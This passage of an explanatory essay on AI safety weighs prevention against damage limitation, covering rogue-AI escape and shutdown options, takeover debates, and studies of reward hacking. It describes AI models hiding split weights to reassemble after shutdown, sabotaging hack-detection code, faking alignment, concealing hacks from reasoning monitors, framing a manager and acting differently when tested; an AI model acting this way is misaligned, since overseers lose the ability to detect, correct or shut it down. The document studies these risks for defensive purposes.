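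Circuit-breakers also suit fast failures better than slow ones. In "slow capture", which Gruetzemacher counts as accidental, a society comes to depend on AI over many years, while people forget how to do the work and stop checking it. A switch triggered by sudden changes would never trip. If somebody turned the systems off by hand, there might be nobody left who could run the hospitals or the grid without them.

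Containing an adversarial AI does not get rid of it. Suppose that before anyone cuts it off, the AI splits up its weights and hides the pieces on thousands of home computers, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program finds reports that the emergency is over and the networks are back, it reassembles the AI, which now knows how people responded the first time. HIV similarly lies dormant in a patient's cells and returns after treatment stops. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions. The only sure way he identifies is to keep some restrictions permanently or replace the equipment, and he doubts that people would do either unless the damage had been close to existential.

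The most important part of his proposal is for governments and companies to identify in advance the cases that would be impossible to recover from, and make them damaging but recoverable. For example, engineers could build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from people, with the check built into the hardware so that no software can override it. Every large power station could keep a physical off switch that no cyberattack can bypass. These safeguards would rely on physical and mathematical limits that hold however clever the AI is, leaving it only riskier methods, such as trying to persuade people to help.

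*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that hardening, if it worked, would protect against rogue AI and also stop a hostile state or a single company from using a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to seize power. But the defenders would need a complete list of the ways to lose control for good, because the AI could use any one they had missed. Gruetzemacher calls this kind of work politically tractable because it doesn't require anyone to slow AI down, but he also says it is unclear which organisation could manage such an ambitious project, and that many of the measures may achieve little unless they are adopted worldwide.

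### When the response does the damage

Shutting down a country's networks or electricity to stop a rogue AI would hurt many people, just as an immune response can harm its host. The most severe options for fighting a rogue AI might do more harm to people than to the AI.

Vermeer (2025) examined three of these options for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed the AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and threatened catastrophe, and he looked for methods the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

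The most violent option for disabling an AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. But a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and many data centres are probably well shielded. The pulses could therefore wreck the power grid but leave the computers that the AI runs on intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

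Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do. One approach is to disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Most look-ups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the directory expired. However, the system exists for people's convenience, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another approach is to unplug the internet physically, but it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables in service or planned, along with satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic but not stop all of it. People would also have to hunt for the AI without the internet.

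The last option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. One program might copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another might seek out the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these options more promising but highly speculative. Tight human control may leave the hunter program too weak to win, but without that control it could become the next problem. The hunter's main advantage is that it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power.

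Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so preventing the crisis matters most. This is reasonable for an AI that has already spread worldwide. It has little bearing on earlier stages, because he deliberately left out more local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He also notes that planning with other countries in advance could make better options available.

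Preparing for a shutdown would also make officials more willing to order one. Suppose that shutting down a country's networks for a week would do £10 billion of damage, and that a rogue AI would do £200 billion if left alone. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is worth ordering once the chance that the threat is real exceeds 5%. If hospitals and food suppliers have prepared well enough to halve the shutdown's damage, the threshold falls to 2.5%, so officials can act sooner and on weaker evidence. If the shutdown has only a 50% chance of working, either threshold doubles.

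Tolerance makes resistance more effective in the body, too. Medzhitov and colleagues point out that a host whose tissues can withstand more damage can safely mount a stronger and longer immune response. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster, although he says no country has acted on their findings. He also hopes that a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI from trying to take over. This is more doubtful, and he acknowledges that an AI that expected to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

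### Is there a second try?

AI safety researchers disagree deeply about whether people could recover from losing control of a very capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* that recovery would be impossible. They think that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

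Engineers usually learn from their failures. When a rocket explodes, they fix the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superhuman AI. In their view, developers can practise on weaker systems that couldn't take over, but they need to know how a system will behave when it can. They can find out only by building one, and if it behaves badly, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.

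Others expect AI to fail gradually, in ways that people can correct. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. Failures would then come in many sizes, with small ones first. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an AI company objects that the book's case can't be tested. Kraus (2025) is less dismissive in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, but considers the argument far from settled.

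The break-ins of 2026 give some support to those who expect gradual failures, because the damage was limited and the developers then strengthened their safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since none of those agents was capable of taking over the world. Their critics object that, by this reasoning, no number of survivable failures would count against the theory. But a claim can be hard to test and still be true, and a decisive test of this one may require the disaster it predicts.

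Some evidence could still change this assessment without a disaster. A sudden break would become less plausible if safeguards designed for weak models kept working on much stronger ones, or if models behaved the same whether or not they thought anyone was watching. The second kind of evidence is hard to get at present because the newest models often suspect that they are being tested.

Whether a harm can be tolerated may also depend on how early people act. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has just escaped but still depends on computers that people can find and switch off. Once it has copies in many places, it is much harder to stop, like an infection that has passed its critical density. A developer that notices within an hour could get a second try, but one that takes ten days, as OpenAI did in July, could get none.

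Even someone who mostly agrees with the gradualists has reason not to count on a second try. Suppose the first attempt to control a superhuman AI has a 20% chance of failing, and such a failure has only a 10% chance of being final. That single attempt then carries a 2% chance of a final loss, twice the yearly risk in the arithmetic of ruin.

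## Does living with misbehaviour make it more common?

A developer that expects a second try may tolerate minor misbehaviour in the meantime. In animals, tolerance can make a disease more common because infected hosts live longer and infect others. An AI model in use has no such built-in feedback. Its weights normally stay fixed, so an agent that deletes the wrong file today is no more likely to do it tomorrow. Agents can join in one another's misbehaviour, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face, but they do so whether or not anyone has limited the damage. Tolerance itself can make misbehaviour more common only if the misbehaviour gets back into training, or if people miss its warning signs or grow careless.

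### When cheating pays in training

The route through training has the best evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests may write one that quits before the tests run, and the scoring software may record this as a pass. Nobody will use the program, so the cheating does almost no direct harm, and a developer might decide to tolerate it.

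Anthropic published evidence in November 2025 that living with misbehaviour can be a mistake. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about several ways to cheat, either in made-up training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it became more likely to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while wanting something else.

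A one-line change to the instructions greatly weakened this effect. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour was 75% to 90% lower. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The usual explanation is that a model learns from human writing that people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways. Rewarding cheating then strengthens the other kinds of dishonesty too, unless the cheating was permitted.

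Evolutionary biology has an equation for this kind of side effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that anyone can judge from the model's answers alone, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = covariance of reinforcement and the trait

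where reinforcement is how many times as likely a training step makes each answer. A trait spreads if it tends to appear in the answers that training reinforces, even if the scoring ignores it.

Suppose a model cheats in 20% of its attempts. It lies to the user in half of those attempts and in 5% of the others, so it lies in 14% of all attempts. If a training step makes each cheating attempt 1.5 times as likely and each of the others 0.875 times as likely, cheating rises to 30% and lying to 18.5%, even though the scoring didn't reward lying. Now suppose the model has permission to cheat and lies in only 5% of attempts, whether or not it cheats. The same training step increases cheating just as much, but lying stays at 5%.

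Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model that answered arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, which was often wrong, and training rewarded only correct answers. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured change in how easily wrong hints swayed the model. In a simpler simulation, a trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread, however closely it was linked to reward. This is a reason to remove a bad trait while it is rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make misaligned traits more common.

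### How well the result holds up

Other researchers have found the same effect, but its size varies a lot. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models. When the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most versions of the training. In the worst of these runs, average misalignment across the tests was between 4% and 6%. Models that had learned about cheating from documents reached 6% to 13%, although two of the four never learned to cheat this way.

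Most of the increase among these document-trained models came from one scenario. The model plays a trading assistant that will gain influence if its firm catches another human manager breaking the rules, and it has a chance to frame one. One model framed a manager 65% of the time. But the same model also drifted towards misalignment when the researchers trained it without any opportunity to cheat, so the cheating may not be the whole explanation. Permission to cheat did not clearly help in these experiments. Models given inoculation prompts had the highest scores on two of the tests, but the researchers tried each prompt in only one run of one small model.

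In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, but those that had permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. So did models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

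Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The models then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once they had learned to cheat, they were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

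Inoculation prompting has thus worked in two of these three studies, but it may work less completely than it appears to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its full title that misalignment can remain behind "contextual triggers" after common interventions, so a model that passes ordinary tests might still misbehave in particular circumstances.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and found that it improved on subjects outside its training and on separate alignment tests. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried.

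None of these experiments suggests that limiting damage is itself harmful. A backup protects a company's files without rewarding the agent that deleted them. The feedback begins when a developer trains a model on misbehaviour that scored well, and misbehaviour that does little damage is easier to overlook. It could also begin after release, if a developer trains on customers' ratings and customers give high marks to work without knowing that someone else repaired its faults.

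### When penalties teach concealment

Penalising cheating, the obvious alternative, can make a model hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the notes it writes before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the answers that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

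If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would think that cheating had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks out of its reasoning. The percentages come from a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

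This is a problem with resistance rather than tolerance, and it resembles how pathogens evolve to evade a host's defences. It doesn't mean that developers should reward cheating they notice. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a third option in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They add two small sets of parameters to a model. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training changes only one of them, which the researchers remove after training. According to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the other set also gets some training on its own, because otherwise nothing would directly train the model that remains once the first set is removed.

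Removing the first set can also prevent cheating that the monitor missed, perhaps because the missed cheating relies on much of the same learning. Hu and colleagues have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

### Fewer symptoms, fewer warnings

Infections without clear symptoms are harder to detect, and Vale and colleagues warn that drugs which limit damage could help a disease spread unnoticed to less tolerant hosts. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a company's agent wrongly deletes files 100 times a year, and 30 of these deletions lead to a complaint. The company then installs software that restores deleted files automatically, and complaints fall to three. A developer that relies on complaints would conclude that the agent had improved by 90%, although it misbehaves as often as before. Another customer without the software would still suffer the full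 damage.

Developers' other ways of looking for misbehaviour are not yet reliable. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of the misalignment behind its models' break-ins in 2026. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested whether seven existing safety benchmarks predicted the misalignment that models developed during reinforcement learning. Most did not. The best predictor, a benchmark of how readily a model adopts the user's opinions, was strong in one training environment, moderate in another and of no clear use in a third.

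A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act well, although the differences were small and the study covered only two models. OpenAI reports that by the end of one reinforcement learning run, a model's reasoning about how it was being assessed had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was in a test.

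These results make it plausible that a developer could miss misbehaviour when somebody else has limited its damage. They don't show that damage limitation has caused this in practice. Software also has an advantage over a body, because the program that restores a deleted file can report the deletion.

### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, that safety measures may themselves make a disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't keep her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

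1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

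The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and one after ten more years of safety work would kill a million. If the later failure is certain, the safety work has made things 100 times worse. But if the work cuts the chance of that failure below 1%, it saves lives on average. Safety measures are therefore worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than the delay increases the damage.

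This standard is demanding when the damage grows quickly, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet it. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and each further step towards perfection is harder than the last. AI might help with safety as it becomes more capable, but its ability to do harm grows too, and even a brief period when that exceeds its ability to prevent harm could be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to expect imperfect safety, but they don't make failure certain.

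The comparison with the climber also assumes that an early failure ends the climb. AI companies kept developing more capable models after the break-ins of 2026, and they might do the same after a worse incident. People who had refused safety measures would then suffer both the early failure and the later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is obviously right if nothing can be done for the town or the city. They reply that destroying the village might lead people to protect the town better, and accept that the overall effect of safety measures in such cases is complicated.

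They also consider damage limitation, which they compare to putting a net under the climber. They don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they think damage limitation would do little against a final disaster, since undoing harm takes more precision than causing it. They add that it could backfire by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, it does either 25 or 225 units, an average of 125.

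That calculation leaves out the main purpose of damage limitation. If the same measures also halved the damage from any failure, the average would fall to 62.5. Another problem is that Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If good emergency planning kept the deaths from an AI accident to 9,000, the accident would not count, so the "first failure" would come later and involve more powerful AI. Successful damage limitation would then look like a dangerous delay, even though people would have had an unmistakable warning.

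The argument is strongest against a measure that lets developers build more powerful AI without making a disaster much less likely or less severe. It also holds only if an early failure is likely to change what developers do next. It is a weak argument against backups or narrow permissions unless these lead people to take greater risks.

### Does protection make people careless?

Cappelen and colleagues suggest one way that living with misbehaviour could make it more common. If AI seems safe, investors may put more money into it, which could bring dangerous AI sooner. They give no data, but researchers in other fields have often tested the broader idea, known as risk compensation, that people who feel protected take more risks.

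The best-known claim is from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously. He argued that the extra deaths, notably among pedestrians, had cancelled out the benefit. Later work on seat belts did not support this. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), which used data on seat belt use across the United States, found no significant evidence that seat belts made people drive carelessly. It also found that they reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated.

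Research on bicycle helmets has had similar results. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019). Eighteen found no sign that helmets encourage risk-taking, three were mixed, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

Some protection does change behaviour. In an experiment with Munich taxis that Aschenbrenner and Biehl described in 1994, drivers of cabs with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers of cabs without them. Anti-lock brakes probably differ from seat belts in this respect because better brakes let a driver go faster, which is useful to a taxi driver, while a seat belt does nothing noticeable until there is a crash.

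The closest parallel to tolerance is naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses but does not treat addiction. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, found that American laws widening access to naloxone led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, with no overall fall in deaths. They suggested that people might take more risks when a remedy is available, and that people saved by naloxone may go on using opioids, much as a tolerant host goes on carrying a pathogen. But Rees and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, linked such laws to 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. States with different drug problems passed these laws at different times, so it is hard to separate the laws' effects from those of other changes.

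Limits on AI agents are more like anti-lock brakes than seat belts, because they let companies do something they already want to do. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing its coding agent cut permission requests to its own staff by 84%. This reduction was deliberate and may well have been sensible, since people who receive too many requests tend to approve them without reading them. But it means more actions go ahead without anyone checking them.

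Carelessness would have to increase a great deal to cancel out the benefit of a good safeguard. If a sandbox cuts the harm per instance by 90%, misbehaviour would have to become ten times as common before total harm returned to its old level. The greater danger comes from harms the sandbox doesn't limit. If a company gives a sandboxed agent five times as much work, it may lose fewer files but receive five times as many wrong answers.

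### Keeping the warnings and removing the reward

Experiments support the idea that training can make tolerated misbehaviour more common, and they show that penalising misbehaviour can lead models to conceal it. Missed warnings and human carelessness could plausibly also make AI misbehaviour more common, but this has not yet been demonstrated. Developers can interrupt each of these effects more easily if they record misbehaviour separately from the damage it does.

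An organisation could log every wrong action it discovers, including those that its software reversed at once. It could also review a random sample of tasks, whether or not anyone complained. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of tasks and reviewers always recognise it, checking 300 tasks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. That chance doesn't depend on how much harm each case did, so backups don't affect it. Reviewers need to examine the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, since Google's model stopped mentioning many of its hacks.

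Public records can also include harmless cases that serve as warnings. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research and some found ways to hack their reward. The experiment apparently hurt nobody.

A record helps only if somebody acts on it. When developers find a hack, they can close the loophole before training continues. Doing so kept the models in Jose and Stastny's experiment from becoming more misaligned. Developers can also keep one monitor entirely out of the scoring, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade it. Some evidence suggests that correction works in practice. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind its models' break-ins became less common in successive models, and thinks improved training environments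 were responsible, though it could not identify a single root cause.

Records of misbehaviour need some care because future models may learn from them. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about reward hacking could change how often it hacked, and most of the change came in roughly the first 59 million tokens (short pieces of text). Golechha and colleagues found that such documents made two of their four models more misaligned even before any reinforcement learning. Both experiments used far more text on the subject than a model would normally see, so ordinary incident reports probably pose much less risk. Developers can still filter detailed transcripts of misbehaviour out of their training data while keeping them available to investigators.

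## How should effort be divided between prevention and damage limitation?

Money a developer spends on reviewing its agents' work or closing loopholes in training isn't available for backups or emergency drills. Economists have a standard way to analyse this choice. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) separates spending that makes a loss less likely, called self-protection, from spending that makes it smaller, called self-insurance. For example, a smoking ban makes a warehouse fire less likely, and sprinklers make it less destructive. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same distinction to the security of countries.

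For AI, self-protection means preventing misbehaviour, and self-insurance means damage limitation.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a company spends x on prevention and y on damage limitation. The probability of a loss, p, falls as x rises, and the size of the loss, L, falls as y rises. Then

total cost = p(x) × L(y) + x + y

The product is the expected loss, and the rest is what the company spends to reduce it. To keep the total as low as possible, the company should go on spending on each defence until the last pound saves exactly one pound of expected loss:

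−p′(x) × L(y) = 1

−p(x) × L′(y) = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in probability for each extra pound spent on prevention, and L′(y) is the change in the loss for each extra pound spent on damage limitation. Both are negative, hence the minus signs. If even the first pound spent on a defence would save less than a pound, the company should spend nothing on it.

The conditions mean that prevention is worth more when the loss is large, and damage limitation is worth more when the loss is likely. Each defence also makes the other less valuable, because good backups reduce what the company would lose if prevention failed, and good prevention means it seldom needs the backups.

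To illustrate this with invented numbers, measure everything in millions of pounds and let

p = 0.1 × e⁻ˣ

L = U + 100 × e⁻ʸ

With no spending, there is a 10% chance of a loss. The loss has an irreducible part, U, and a reducible part that starts at £100 million. Every £0.69 million spent on prevention halves the probability of a loss, and every £0.69 million spent on damage limitation halves the reducible part.

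If U is zero, the expected loss is 10 × e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾, so only the total spending matters. The best total is about £2.3 million, which cuts the expected loss from £10 million to £1 million. The company can spend it all on prevention, all on damage limitation, or divide it in any way, but only because the example makes the two defences equally effective.

If U is 1,000, the company should spend about £4.7 million on prevention and nothing on damage limitation. Spending £0.69 million on damage limitation would reduce the loss only from £1,100 million to £1,050 million, while spending it on prevention would halve the chance of any loss. A company that relied on damage limitation alone would have an expected loss of more than £100 million, however much it spent.

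But prevention may have limits. Suppose nothing can push the probability below 5%, so only the first £0.69 million of prevention is useful. If U is zero, the limit hardly matters, because the company can put the remaining £1.6 million into damage limitation and still reduce its expected loss to £1 million. If U is 1,000, neither defence can remove an expected loss of £50 million.

| Irreducible loss (U) | Lowest possible probability | Prevention | Damage limitation | Expected loss left | Total cost |
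|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Any split of 2.3 | Any split of 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | No limit | 4.7 | 0 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 5% | Up to 0.7 | The rest of 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 51 | 53.3 |

The case in the last row is by far the most dangerous, but the company spends less than half as much on it as on the case in the second row, because nothing more is worth buying. A low safety budget can therefore mean that a risk is small or that nobody knows how to reduce it. Research that lowered the 5% limit would be worth about £10 million for each percentage point. Without such research, the company's only other option is avoidance, and it should use the system only if the benefits exceed £53.3 million.

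### What the model leaves out

The model does not include an adversary. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) points out that when one target protects itself, terrorists switch to targets with weaker protection. Hackers who use prompt injection may switch targets in the same way, so a company's prevention can reduce its own risk by more than it reduces society's. An AI agent that wanted to do damage could also look for whichever defence people had neglected.

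The model also assumes that spending on one defence has no effect on how well the other works. Suppose prevention and backups each fail 10% of the time. The company loses its data 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if any agent that gets past the safeguards can also delete the backups.

Nobody knows the value of U for advanced AI. The model uses an average, so a 1% chance that U is 1,000 counts the same as a certain U of 10. If prevention has no limit, it is then best to spend £2.4 million on prevention, hardly more than when U is zero. If the chance that U is 1,000 is 20%, this rises to £3.4 million. But an average is a poor guide to a loss that would be final, because gains in other outcomes can't make up for it.

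U is hard to price. Cook and Graham noted in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (1977) that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that a market can value, but not things without a substitute, such as a human life.

Cautious people won't always prefer prevention, even for ordinary losses. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) discusses this as one of the subject's classical puzzles. Suppose someone with £100 might lose £50. If they spend £5 on prevention and the loss happens anyway, they have £45 left, compared with £50 if they had done nothing. If they spend £5 on damage limitation that cuts the loss to £30, they have at least £65. A person who mainly fears the worst outcome may therefore prefer damage limitation. This reasoning doesn't apply to a loss that would kill everyone, because nobody would survive to be £5 worse off.

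Insurance can also change the balance between prevention and damage limitation. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, summarises Ehrlich and Becker's result that insurance tends to replace damage limitation but may encourage prevention. A company has less reason to pay for backups if an insurer will cover the loss. But if the insurer charges less when accidents are less likely, prevention also lowers the company's premiums. Insurers can price this way only if they can tell careful companies from careless ones.

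### When a mixture is best

Many plants have moderate amounts of both resistance and tolerance. Biologists have tried to explain this because a completely resistant plant gains nothing from tolerance, so natural selection might be expected to favour only one of the two defences. Fornoni, Núñez-Farfán and colleagues (2004) used a mathematical model in *Evolution of mixed strategies of plant defense allocation against natural enemies* to show how a mixture can evolve. A mixture can be best if the burden of each defence rises more steeply than its benefits, because a little of both then burdens the plant less than a lot of one. If the two defences largely duplicate each other, selection can instead favour plants that specialise in one.

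Treatments for infection follow a similar pattern. In Hozé and colleagues' models, adding a tolerance drug to a conventional one saved more lives in a short illness but achieved little in a chronic one. These results are a reason to consider mixing prevention and damage limitation for AI, but we can't work out the right proportions from them. Natural selection favours plants that leave more offspring, which is not the same as minimising harm to everyone.

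Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), make a similar case for dividing effort against the worst disasters. They distinguish prevention, which keeps a catastrophe from starting, response, which keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, by which they mean humanity's ability to survive and recover from a global catastrophe. For any particular danger,

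chance of extinction = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 1%. Multiplying them gives a one in 1,000 chance of extinction, so halving any of the three halves the risk. Reducing e by half a percentage point would do this, but reducing c by the same amount would barely help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing what it would cost to halve each probability, rather than how many percentage points it would fall for a given sum.

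The argument for a mixture depends on each halving of a layer's probability being harder than the last. Suppose the first halving costs £1 billion in every layer and the second costs £2 billion. With £3 billion, a government could halve one layer's probability twice and cut the risk to a quarter, or halve all three once and cut it to an eighth. With £1 billion, it could afford only one halving, so a mixture makes sense only if the budget is fairly large.

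Some layers are not worth funding. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly be a global catastrophe, so g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies for the survivors.

One example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is an AI agent that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. The danger could grow in a few large steps, leaving few opportunities to respond, and the agent could anticipate the survivors' plans. The paper doesn't work out a budget for this case, but if response and resilience are both this weak, its rule favours prevention.

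They also acknowledge that their calculation ignores how the layers affect one another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, for example, one emergency disabled a safeguard against another. A terrorist attack at one airport had diverted flights to a second, where congestion forced planes to taxi along the runway that others used for take-off, and two planes collided.

The calculation also leaves out lesser disasters. Halving c or e has the same effect on the chance of extinction, but halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that kill many people without killing everyone. Prevention therefore has an advantage if the two reductions take the same effort.

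### Anticipation or resilience?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that governments already spend too much on prevention. In his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers, with resilience, which copes with them once they appear. According to a summary of his work, he argued in the chapter "Anticipation Versus Resilience" that resilience is worse only when people know what will happen, when, how and to what extent, and act on that knowledge.

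He mainly objects to anticipation because many feared dangers never materialise, and preventing them uses up money that could have been spent on the ones that do. Suppose people fear 20 dangers, only one of which is real, and preventing each costs £1 million. If the real one would do £10 million of damage, preventing all 20 costs £20 million, twice as much as doing nothing. A £3 million emergency service that halves the damage from any danger brings the total cost to £8 million, and it also helps with dangers nobody thought of. But if the real danger would do £100 million of damage, preventing all 20 is much cheaper than relying on the emergency service, which would bring the total cost to £53 million.

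Wildavsky also thought that safety and danger often come from the same things. In Social Thought's *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview about his work, he gives the example of chlorine, which makes water safer to drink but also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. AI safeguards can have similar side effects. The commercial models that refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs did so because of safeguards meant to prevent hacking.

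A chapter that Wildavsky wrote with Dennis Coyle for *Searching for Safety* deals with the human body's defences. In a review of the book, Katzman describes the chapter as illustrating the body's ability to overcome infectious disease. That ability supports resilience in Wildavsky's sense, but not necessarily tolerance in the biologists' sense. When immune cells kill bacteria that have already invaded, the body is coping with a danger after it appears, but it does so by resistance. The body also relies on anticipation to protect organs that can't bear much damage, such as the brain, which the skull shields before any injury occurs.

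Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, criticises Wildavsky for concluding too much from life having become safer while new technologies spread. Scientists discovered many hazards through careful monitoring, often with government support, and public health might not have improved so much without that monitoring. Short also objects that Wildavsky pays little attention to who bears the harm. People who suffer from someone else's experiment may take little comfort from the knowledge it produces.

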